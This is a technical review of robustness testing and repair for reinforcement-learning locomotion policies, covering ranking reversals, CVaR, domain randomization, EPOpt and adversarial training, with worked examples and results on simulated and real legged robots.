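| HalfCheetah and Hopper | Default | 50.3 | 91.1 | 79.2 |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper | Extrapolation | 21.1 | 24.4 | 37.4 |

Without Pendulum, PPO has the highest default score and the 15-point gap shrinks to less than half a point. The equal default scores were also a coincidence, since PPO failed on Pendulum and A2C scored only 15% on Hopper. The 15-point gap is therefore not evidence that A2C is more robust than PPO at walking.

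On the two walking bodies, PPO leads EPOpt-PPO in the default setting and trails it in extrapolation. Most of this reversal comes from Hopper, where EPOpt-PPO's default score was 58.62% with a standard deviation of 47.51. That spread is consistent with three runs that nearly always succeeded and two that nearly always failed. PPO's 27-point default lead on Hopper is therefore only 1.1 standard errors. EPOpt-PPO's 11-point extrapolation lead there is 1.2 standard errors, and its 41-point interpolation lead is right at the threshold.

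Hand-chosen ranges can also produce an "extreme" test that isn't hard. On the hill-climbing task, A2C's score rose from 80% in the default test to 84% in interpolation and 90% in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues explain that many of the extreme settings gave the car a strong push, making the hill easy to climb.

Their main finding is that plain methods generalize better than specialized ones, although EPOpt-PPO beats PPO in all three columns of averages and has the highest interpolation score of any method. The finding depends on the low scores of the other specialized combinations. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of default episodes, EPOpt-PPO with a recurrent network in 6%, and the two versions of RL² in 46% and 22%. Plain methods were therefore the safer choice for someone who couldn't check whether training had worked, but EPOpt-PPO with the feed-forward network was at least as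 good as PPO for someone who could.

### Three summaries with three different winners

Even with no noise at all, the winner can depend on the summary. Suppose three policies have these success rates (invented), and all five conditions count equally:

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Heavier torso | 100% | 55% | 75% |
| Slippery floor | 95% | 50% | 70% |
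| Weaker motors | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Push | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| **Average** | **69%** | 51% | 65% |
| **Worst case** | 20% | **45%** | 40% |
| **CVaR, worst 40%** | 25% | 45% | **50%** |

Policy A has the best average, B the best worst case and C the best CVaR, though C's lead depends on the fraction used for CVaR. B leads if the fraction is below about 27%, C between 27% and 80%, and A above 80%. Someone who chooses the fraction after seeing the table can therefore rank any of the three first.

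The choice should depend on what the robot will do. The average is reasonable if a fall has minor consequences and the robot will meet the five conditions about equally often. If one fall could destroy the robot, the worst case matters more, although none of these policies would be good enough in that case. CVaR at 40% suits a user who can accept some falls but not a policy that does badly in several conditions.

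The choice of baseline can also change which method ranks first. Chen and colleagues group robust methods into five families and calculate each family's gain against two baselines, over tasks that include walking, driving and handling objects. Methods that learn a generative model of the physics from recorded data rank first when compared with the average of all standard algorithms, with a gain of 9.8 points. When compared only with the algorithm they were built on, they rank fourth, with a gain of 2.5 points and an interval that includes zero, so most of the 9.8-point gain came from starting with a strong algorithm.

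### A learned policy and a planner on the Unitree Go1

*Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared a PPO policy with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement with a physics model. The MPC planner tries several action sequences in MuJoCo and uses the best one. Both controllers made a simulated 12-kilogram Go1 walk in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second.

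Without disturbances, the learned policy did better. It swayed less from side to side and used 41% less energy for the same weight and distance. Akki and Chen then pushed the robot harder and harder until some part other than a foot touched the ground. These are the limits they report, in newtons:

| Direction of push | Learned policy | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 520 | 260 |
| Backward | 950 | 330 |
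| Sideways (+y) | 210 | 290 |
| Sideways (−y) | 250 | 340 |
| **Average** | **482.5** | 305 |
| **Lowest** | 210 | **260** |

The learned policy performs better than MPC on average, but not when pushes come from the worst direction. On these figures, a user who doesn't know where pushes will come from would choose MPC, despite its higher energy use.

MPC's lead in the worst direction is weak evidence, though. The learned policy's figures are the largest forces the robot withstood, but MPC's are the forces at which it failed. The largest force MPC withstood is therefore one step below 260 newtons, and if the force rose in steps of 50, the two controllers would tie at 210. The paper reports no repeated trials or error margins. Li and colleagues' push tests on the G1 humanoid suggest that the timing of a push within the stride can also change a limit by more than 50 newtons.

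The 950-newton figure is hard to believe. In a separate test, Akki and Chen applied 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds, and the backward push left the learned policy close to failure, with the robot's base "barely touching the ground". If the 950-newton push lasted equally long, it would change the robot's speed by 16 metres per second. The policy's average depends heavily on this figure. If its backward limit were 150 newtons, the average would be 283, below MPC's 305.

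After its torso touched the ground, the robot could often get up and walk on under MPC but struggled to do so with the learned policy, so a failure rule that allowed recoveries might raise MPC's limits. However, the planner predicts movements with the same physics engine that runs the test, so its model is more accurate than any model of a real robot. Akki and Chen also found that the learned policy slowed down on slippery and uneven ground, but they didn't test MPC there, so this doesn't show that MPC would do better.

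### Reward and success on a real Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies with a limit on how low the return may fall in the worst fraction α of cases. A smaller α makes a policy more cautious. They compared two of these policies with ordinary PPO on a real four-legged Go2 robot, which walked on flat ground, over a ramp, and on artificial grass that hid soft football cones 11 centimetres high.

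| Ground | Measure | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The table shows a trade-off between walking fast and completing the course. PPO has the highest reward rate on flat ground and stays ahead of the most cautious policy on all three surfaces. The three policies have the same success rate on flat ground, but PPO has the lowest on the other two surfaces. PPO's ranking appears to reverse only if its reward rate on flat ground is compared with its success rate on the other surfaces, which changes the measure as well as the terrain.

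The success rates are also uncertain. Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials for each entry, although figures such as 30% and 70% fit 20 trials better. With 15 trials, the 30-point gap between PPO and the most cautious policy on grass is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 40-point gap between PPO and the α = 0.25 policy on the ramp is 2.4 standard errors.

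The most cautious policy's failures on the ramp were often harmless. It couldn't climb the ramp in about 30% of trials, and these made up two thirds of its failures. When PPO failed, it tended to lose its balance. A tester who counted only falls would probably find a larger difference between the two policies.

Choosing a policy by reward can discard the safest one. Zeng and Dixit also ran a program that picked among the three policies while the robot walked, based on the reward each had collected so far. On grass, the program stopped using the α = 0.05 policy, even though it had the highest success rate there. They acknowledge that their program doesn't favour safer policies with lower reward.

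Their simulated tests are stronger evidence about the training methods, with ten training runs for each of six settings. The winner depended on the disturbance:

- Small values of α did best with drifting speed readings, commands delayed by 0.05 seconds, rough ground and pushes. With drifting readings or delayed commands, the α = 0.05 policies had nearly twice PPO's return.
- α = 0.25 did best with changed friction and outdated sensor readings.
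- PPO did best with changed joint gains and on a 20-degree slope.

The α = 0.25 policies scored about the same as PPO in the training environment, so their better results with changed friction show a gain in robustness with little loss in score, not a reversal in ranking. Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO won where conditions were closest to training. This is doubtful, because training used flat ground and joint gains of 22 to 27, while the test used gains of 10 to 50.

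Chen and colleagues also found that the leading method on Hopper depended on the type of disturbance. SAC with domain randomization led under changed dynamics and delays, while ATLA-SA led under disturbed observations and commands. *Robust Gymnasium* likewise warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect the evaluation. At a minimum, both controllers need the same test. When *MSK-Bench* directly compares two different kinds of method, it uses the same success rule and the same distribution and size of disturbances for both.

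### How often reversals hold up

The table lists six apparent reversals from the studies by Packer and colleagues, Zeng and Dixit, and Akki and Chen. For the Go2, it shows the terrain with the larger difference. The brackets give each difference in standard errors.

| Comparison | Lead in normal conditions | Opposite lead in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt-PPO over A2C, six tasks | 7.3 points (1.4) | 4.5 points (1.4) |
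| PPO over A2C, six tasks | 0.1 points (0.0) | 15.4 points (8.0) |
| PPO over EPOpt-PPO, Hopper | 26.9 points (1.1) | 11.0 points (1.2) |
| PPO over α = 0.05, Go2 on grass | 0.30 reward per second (3.2) | 30 points of success (1.9) |
| PPO over α = 0.25, Go2 on the ramp | 0.04 reward per second (0.4) | 40 points of success (2.4) |
| Learned policy over MPC, Go1 | 41% less energy | 50 newtons in the worst direction |

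None of the six comparisons passes both tests. In two of them, both differences could easily be noise. In two others, the controllers tie in normal conditions and differ clearly in changed ones, although one of those differences arises because PPO failed to learn Pendulum. The most cautious Go2 policy comes closest to a reversal, but only if we accept the switch from reward to success as the measure. The Go1 comparison has no repeated trials, so we can't test it.

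Most of these studies were too small to detect a reversal, so we can't conclude from them that reversals are rare. If the differences between EPOpt-PPO and A2C are as large as they appear, an 80% chance of confirming each one would require about 19 training runs per method, and Packer and colleagues had five.

The ranking of two individual controllers can reverse sharply between score and robustness, and other training runs don't matter to that comparison. Wei and colleagues' linear Walker2d controller had a much higher return than the hand-designed SIMBICON controller, but it survived none of their four changes, while SIMBICON survived them all.

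## Repairing a fragile policy by training on many simulated models

The obvious way to repair a policy that fails a stress test is to retrain it in the conditions that made it fall. Choosing those conditions takes some care, because training on a condition can change the gait, and that condition then no longer tests how the policy copes with something unfamiliar.

### From a failed test to a training range

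Suppose a tester has swept four parameters for a four-legged robot (all numbers invented):

| Change | What the robot will meet | Where the policy starts to fall | Training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0–3 kg | 6 kg | none, keep at 0 |
| Motor strength | 90–100% | 70% | none, keep at 100% |
| Friction | 0.4–1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35–1.0 |
| Action delay | 0–25 ms | 15 ms | 0–30 ms |

The policy can handle heavier payloads and weaker motors than the robot will encounter, so payload and motor strength can keep their normal values in training. Low friction and long delays cause falls within the expected conditions, so training has to cover the expected range of each, plus a small margin. If the robot fell in random draws that combined a 3-kilogram payload with 90% motor strength, both would have to vary in training as well.

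Failures on hardware can set the range too. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes gaits that worked in simulation but made real robots stumble when a foot landed at an unusual angle. To prevent this, it added random ground heights, 10 centimetres apart, to the training terrain. Training still began on flat ground so that the robot could learn the intended style first. The robot's planned use can also set the range. Matsuzawa and colleagues varied their robot's base mass from 1 kilogram below normal to 5 kilograms above to cover the navigation equipment it would carry.

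### Domain randomization step by step

Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of the simulation:

1. Choose a distribution $q$ over the parameters $\xi$, such as friction between 0.35 and 1.0 with every value equally likely.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a new $\xi$ and set up the simulation with it. Masses and friction usually stay fixed for the episode, while sensor noise changes at every step.
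3. Run the current policy without giving it $\xi$.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise the average return.
5. Repeat with new draws.

The training objective is therefore

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim q}\,[J(\pi_\theta,\xi)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network.

Simulating many robots in parallel makes this training fast. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 on 8,192 simulated robots at once. Training for 250 million steps took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

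*Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) uses a typical set of ranges. It varies joint gains and motor strength by 10% either way and friction by 30%. It also adds payloads of up to 5 kilograms, shifts them by up to 10 centimetres, delays the system by up to 15 milliseconds and pushes the robot by up to 1 metre per second.

A policy that can't tell which $\xi$ it has must use actions that work reasonably well for all of them. For example, a robot can't accelerate faster than $\mu g$ without slipping. This limit is 9.8 metres per second squared at a friction coefficient of 1.0 and 3.4 at 0.35, so a policy that can't detect the difference has to start and brake gently on every floor. A policy with memory can adjust after a few slips, which is why many teams use recurrent networks, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*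 (2021) notes.

A program can also set the width of the distribution of simulated models. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) widens the distribution only while the policy succeeds in a required share of training episodes. A tester can therefore use the stress test's success criterion to limit how wide the distribution becomes.

### EPOpt: updating on the worst episodes

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average return, so a policy can score well while still falling in the hardest tenth of the simulations. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains on the worst cases instead. It draws a set of models, runs one episode in each, keeps the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns and updates the policy only on those. This approximately maximizes CVaR with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it keeps every episode and becomes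 ordinary domain randomization.

Here is one update with ten invented episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Torso mass (kg) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 3,400 | 3,350 | 3,300 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 2,900 | 2,600 | 1,950 | 800 | 400 |

The average return is 2,500. The algorithm discards eight episodes and keeps the two with returns of 800 and 400, both run with heavy torsos. Their average, 600, is the estimate of CVaR that the update is meant to raise.

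The update makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than a baseline, which is a prediction of the return. Rajeswaran and colleagues fitted the baseline only to the episodes they kept. If the baseline were 600, an episode with a return of 800 would count as 200 better than expected and one with a return of 400 as 200 worse, so the policy would move towards what it did in the better one. With a baseline of 2,500, both would count as bad, and the update could only discourage what the robot did. In their experiments, performance dropped quickly without a baseline.

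Two episodes would be too few in practice. The experiments used 240 models per update, which leaves 24 episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The algorithm ranks episodes by their individual returns, not by the average return on each model, so an unlucky episode on an easy model can rank among the worst.

### Why a small ε made early training unstable

Early in training, the robot falls in most episodes. It needs to learn from the few in which it hops well, but with a small $\varepsilon$ the algorithm discards them. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used a small $\varepsilon$ from the start, so they ran the first 100 of 200 updates with $\varepsilon = 1$ before switching to the smaller value.

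*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". In one of its tasks, an agent could reach a target by a short path or a safer long one. The agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but the standard method didn't learn from them because it trains only on the worst episodes, and these were never among the worst. Gradually lowering the fraction of episodes used for training solved the problem.

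Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that learning can also stall when all the worst episodes are equally bad. If both kept episodes had a return of 400, neither would be better than the baseline, so the update would have no basis for changing the policy. On some MuJoCo tasks, the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy.

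*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the episodes but limits the returns of the best ones. In the example above, a cap of 800 would lower eight of the returns to 800 and leave the ninth, which is already 800, unchanged. The policy could then learn from all nine episodes how to avoid a return of 400.

### Results on Hopper and HalfCheetah

For Hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew the torso mass from a normal distribution centred on 6 and limited to between 3 and 9, and also varied friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They tested the policies on a grid of these parameters. They write that a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping for the whole episode without falling, so the last column below gives the approximate share of tests in which the robot fell.

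| Training | Average | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median | Tests below 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, average values | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 | 50–75% |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 25–50% |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 25–50% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 10–25% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 5–10% |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 5–10% |

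Training on many models nearly doubled the average return, and concentrating on the worst episodes then removed most of the remaining falls. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the average return by 5% but more than doubled the 10th-percentile return, which the paper uses in place of the worst case. The 5th-percentile return rose by only a third, because the robot still fell in those tests.

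On HalfCheetah, the policy trained with a small $\varepsilon$ also did well on all the models in the training range. The paper shows this only as a heat map, so there are no returns to compare. Its version of HalfCheetah ends an episode when the head drops too low, so a fall lowers the return, unlike in the standard task.

For the policies trained on many models, these tests mostly measure interpolation, but one experiment tested a change that was absent from training. Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The Hopper policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass too. Randomizing some parameters can therefore help with changes in a parameter that was held fixed. EPOpt's benefit is less certain with other algorithms, since Packer and colleagues found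 that it worked with PPO but hardly at all with A2C.

### Revising the models with data from the target robot

The second half of EPOpt corrects the training distribution. After an episode on the target robot, the program checks how well each candidate model $\xi_i$ predicts the recorded movements and gives it the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\xi_i)}{p_{\text{draw}}(\xi_i)}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\xi_i)$$

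Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the previous belief about the parameters, and $p_{\text{draw}}$ is the distribution that supplied the candidates. Suppose torso masses of 6 and 9 kilograms are equally likely at first, and the recorded movements are four times as probable under the 9-kilogram model as under the 6-kilogram one. The weights become 20% and 80%, so the next round of training draws more heavy torsos.

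In the test, the target was another simulated Hopper, with parameters far from the initial distribution. The policy stayed upright after five target episodes and performed well after 11, whereas training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000. This comparison doesn't count the many simulated training episodes in every round. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and it works poorly if the initial distribution gives the true values almost no probability.

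Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, apply a similar idea to a real two-legged robot. They record the robot's movements under the new conditions, use the recordings to adjust a neural network that predicts its motion, and continue training the policy on the network's predictions. They collect the data with several different policies, because a model trained on only one way of walking makes plausible but wrong predictions about others. The robot carried a payload of up to 80% of its own weight and walked on an oiled surface.

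### Random torques instead of random parameters

Choosing a range for every parameter takes a lot of work. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, disturb the joint torques instead:

$$\tau = k_p(q^*-q) - k_d\dot q + \tau_{\text{step}} + \tau_{\text{episode}}$$

In random force injection, the program draws a new $\tau_{\text{step}}$ every time the PD controller runs. The program draws the actuation offset $\tau_{\text{episode}}$ only once per episode.

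Rapidly changing torques make a joint reach its target earlier or later than usual, much as delay, joint friction or a change in inertia would. A constant torque makes a joint settle away from its target angle, as a payload does.

Extended random force injection (ERFI) combines rapidly changing and constant random torques. One version applies both to every simulated robot. The other, ERFI-50, applies the rapidly changing torques to half of the robots and the constant ones to the other half. Campanaro and colleagues disturb only the joints, because when random forces on the base exceeded just 5 newtons, the robot learned to hop on all four legs at once, a gait that was robust but wasted energy.

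ANYmal policies were trained in one simulator and tested on stairs in another, where success meant covering 2.5 metres in 8 seconds without falling. When the base mass changed, ERFI-50, which combines random force injection with a constant offset, succeeded 53% more often on average than random force injection alone. The offset alone did about as well as ERFI-50, so it probably accounted for most of the gain. Both came close to a conventional policy that used many randomized parameters and a learned motor model, and sometimes beat it.

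### Torques that depend on the robot's state

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* extends this idea, using the fact that changing any parameter in the equation of motion has the same effect as adding a torque that depends on the robot's state. A heavier leg, for example, acts like the normal leg with an extra torque that grows with its acceleration. Ordinary randomization can produce only the torques that the simulator's parameters allow, and random force injection produces torques that don't depend on the state.

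The new method draws a small neural network with random weights for each episode and adds its output to the joint torques:

$$\tau_{\text{extra}} = 50\,\tanh(\text{network}(s))\ \text{N·m}$$

This network is never trained. It may act like a spring in one episode and like an unusual kind of friction in another. It disturbs half of the simulated robots, and the rest train without it.

The table adds the normal condition and ordinary randomization to the earlier figures for the simulated TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid commanded to move at 0.8 metres per second.

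| Actuators | Ordinary randomization | Extended force injection | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Highest damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added joint stiffness | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With the highest damping and friction, policies trained with ordinary randomization lost 60% of their speed, while those trained with force injection or the new method lost about 13%. The new method's lead over force injection in this test therefore comes from its higher speed under normal conditions. Only the stiffness test shows a clear gain in robustness.

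The people who proposed the new method also ran the comparison, and some details make the baselines hard to judge. In another test on the normal robot, ordinary randomization had a typical speed error of 0.20 metres per second at the same command. A robot that averages 0.42 metres per second at a command of 0.8 has an error of at least 0.38, so the two tests must differ. The version of ERFI in the comparison also varied the motor strength by 20% instead of adding a constant torque offset, although the offset was the most useful part of Campanaro and colleagues' method.

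Which of the two baselines does better also depends on the test. When 2,048 simulated robots walked under the usual randomized conditions, ordinary randomization succeeded in 94.1% of episodes, extended force injection in 82.3% and the new method in 99.7%. The paper attributes force injection's lower rate to its inconsistent use during training, but the new method also disturbed only half of the robots. On a real TOCABI robot with extra weight and a soft mat, the policies from all three training runs of the new method succeeded, while the robot fell with all three policies trained with ordinary randomization.

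### Policies that did well without randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the four-legged Laikago without randomized physics and transferred them directly to the real robot. The trotting policies tolerated 9 kilograms of extra mass and a delay of 17 milliseconds in simulation, and 10 kilograms and 16 milliseconds on the real robot. An earlier team had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot.

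Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to design choices. They used soft joint gains and gave the policy an estimate of its body velocity. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the joints four times as stiff, the policies failed on the real robot, even with randomization.

Randomization also reduced some kinds of robustness. In pacing policies without velocity estimates, it lowered the tolerated sideways push from 22 to 13 newtons and the extra mass they could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms, although mass was among the randomized parameters. It raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot's delay was below 4 milliseconds, so this improvement had no practical use.

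Randomization helped when it addressed a known weakness. A policy trained only with delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated delays of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing first and randomizing only the parameters that matter. Other robots may still need randomization. According to *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained without it made the real bicycle fall immediately.

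Naik and colleagues' experiments with friction are weaker counter-evidence. They trained one Go2 policy with friction between 0.6 and 1.0 and another with friction fixed at 1.0, and randomized body properties for both. On carpet, the two policies were almost indistinguishable. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell while walking forward in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. It slipped with both policies when walking backward, and the differences during later commands were minor.

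The researchers conclude that randomizing friction made the robot more stable, but ten trials are too few to confirm this. Two equally good policies would differ by at least as much as three falls to none about one time in five. The difference was much clearer when the robot walked across an incline, where a policy trained without any randomization fell in nine of ten trials despite walking well on flat ground.

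Robustness can come from varied tasks as well as varied physics. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* that training Cassie on many tasks, such as walking at various speeds and heights, helped it withstand disturbances.

### Slower gaits and excessive caution

Randomization lowered the Laikago's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. The policy that Naik and colleagues trained on slopes did not fall on the incline but sometimes stopped halfway. They suspect it had learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

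Wider randomization ranges do not always make a policy slower or less accurate. The bicycle policy trained without randomization was slightly slower in simulation than the one trained with it, though this comparison used a single seed. In the TOCABI study, the error in forward speed on the normal robot was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Training and testing used different simulators, and the narrow ranges probably didn't cover the difference between the two simulators.

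Measuring the robot more accurately can narrow the range of models that training needs to cover. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises identifying the important dynamics first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. For example, if a team measures a payload at 2.8 to 3.2 kilograms, training doesn't need to cover 0 to 10.

### Retesting with fresh conditions

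The four-legged robot in the first example failed at a friction of 0.4, and its new training range goes down to 0.35. Repeating the old test still shows whether the repair worked, but it is now a test of interpolation within the training range.

The tester should therefore set some conditions aside before retraining starts:

| Retest | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures | Friction 0.4, delay 25 ms | Did the repair work? |
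| Normal conditions and old passes | No changes, 5 kg payload, 75% motor strength | Did anything get worse? |
| Beyond the new range | Friction 0.25–0.35, delay 30–45 ms | How soon does performance drop outside training? |
| Changes absent from training | Mass on one calf, a sideways push, a 5-degree slope | Does the repair help elsewhere? |
| New combinations | 3 kg payload, friction 0.4 and 25 ms delay together | Did the separate tests miss something? |

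The tester should run the old and new policies on the same episodes and repeat the retraining with several seeds. Comparing the retrained policies with ones trained for just as long without the new conditions is also useful, because extra training alone can improve a gait.

Rerunning the tests that the old policy passed takes time but is necessary. In Xie and colleagues' work on pacing, the new policy improved threefold on the delay test, but the robot fell after weaker pushes than before. Retesting only delay would not have revealed the second change.

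Some of the fresh conditions can come from another simulator, as in Campanaro and colleagues' test, because a policy may rely on how one physics engine handles contact. Once the tester uses the retest results to choose a new training range, those conditions are no longer fresh, and the next round needs new ones.

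## Repairing a fragile policy by training against an adversary

Domain randomization prepares a policy only for the kinds of changes someone chose to include, and random draws rarely produce the worst combination. In adversarial training, a second policy learns which disturbances do the most harm while the walking policy learns to withstand them.

### The minimax objective

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the walking policy and $\nu_\phi$ the adversary, which outputs a disturbance $w_t$ at every control step. Training looks for

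$$\max_\theta\ \min_\phi\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(s_t),\quad w_t\sim\nu_\phi(s_t),\quad \lVert w_t\rVert\le w_{\max}$$

The inner problem is to find the lowest return that any adversary within the limit can force on a given walking policy. The outer problem is to find the walking policy for which this lowest return is highest. Shi and colleagues' attacks on a frozen ANYmal policy dealt only with the inner problem.

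### Treating a modelling error as an extra force

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance of a given size. Suppose the real robot has masses $M+\Delta M$ instead of $M$, which also changes the gravity and rotation term $c$ by $\Delta c$. Moving the differences to the right of the equation of motion gives

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + f + w, \qquad w = -(\Delta M\,\dot v + \Delta c)$$

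so the changed robot moves exactly like the normal one with an extra force $w$. If someone straps 1 kilogram to Hopper's torso, for example, and the torso accelerates upward at 5 metres per second squared, the payload acts like a downward force of about 15 newtons. In free fall it exerts no force at all. A policy that withstands every force of up to 15 newtons at that spot should therefore also cope with the payload.

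H-infinity control measures robustness by the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t\rVert^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_t \lVert w_t\rVert^2$$

holds for every disturbance when the system starts at rest. Here $y$ combines the errors and motor effort that the designer wants to keep small. This is equivalent to a game in which the adversary tries to maximize $\sum_t(\lVert y_t\rVert^2-\gamma^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2)$ and so pays for every disturbance it makes.

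### RARL

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. In their method, RARL, disturbances cost the adversary nothing, but each force has a maximum size. The game is zero-sum, so whenever the walking policy receives a reward of $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary, run episodes with both policies active, and update the walking policy.
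2. Freeze the walking policy, run new episodes, and update the adversary.
3. Repeat.

Pinto and colleagues keep training the adversary because the walking policy could otherwise learn to counter one fixed pattern of pushes.

They compared RARL with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. RARL used TRPO for both of its policies. They trained 50 policies per task with each method, and these are the returns of the best ones without disturbances:

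| Body | Where the adversary pushes | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |

RARL's best policy was 7% to 8% better on two bodies and about 1% worse on the other two. But averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four, and its results on Hopper varied much less between runs. This may be because RARL mainly reduces the number of failed training runs. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary Walker2d runs produce a stable gait.

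Both methods trained for 500 iterations, but a RARL iteration also includes episodes for updating the adversary. If each policy gets one update per iteration, RARL uses about twice as much simulated experience.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the torso mass and the friction. RARL's policies, which had trained only at the normal values, kept higher returns than the baseline on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. When both were varied together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL's returns were higher for most combinations. They reported these results only as charts of return, so we can't tell how many falls the method prevented.

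### Does resistance to forces carry over to changed mass?

The equation guarantees this only if the adversary can apply the same force as the extra mass would, in the same place. Hopper's adversary pushes the foot. While the foot is on the ground, a downward push mostly presses it into the floor, whereas a heavier torso loads the whole leg. The adversary can reproduce a change in friction more closely because a slippery floor changes the force on the foot itself. Pinto and colleagues observed that their adversary lifted Hopper's foot slightly during contact, which reduced friction.

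Later results are mixed. In Zouitine and colleagues' tests with changed masses and friction, RARL had better worst-case performance than ordinary TD3 on Hopper, Walker and Ant, but better average performance only on Ant.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested the claim on a cart that balances a pole, with 20 training runs per method. All methods used DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. RARL's adversary pushed the pole during training, but the test changed the masses of the pole and cart, without pushes. For the worst combination of masses, the average cost (lower is better) was 21.9 with RARL, 19.4 without an adversary and 11.8 with randomized masses. Training with random forces gave the highest cost, 39.2.

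On a double pendulum, by contrast, training with random forces helped with changed masses. A policy that has passed the push test therefore still needs the payload sweep.

### Baselines and severity

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, compared TRPO and RARL again, with adversaries that push the same parts of the body as in the 2017 study. They also tested RAP, which uses several adversaries, and their own method, ROLAH. These are returns on a normalized scale, first without disturbances and then against a new adversary trained to attack each finished policy:

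| Body and test | TRPO | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

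In Dong and colleagues' tests without disturbances, RARL performed about as well as TRPO on two bodies and slightly worse on HalfCheetah. Their RARL results therefore don't support their claim that learning with adversaries improves performance even when there are no disturbances. Even under attack, RARL was clearly better than TRPO only on Hopper. The large gains reported in 2017 evidently don't appear in every implementation.

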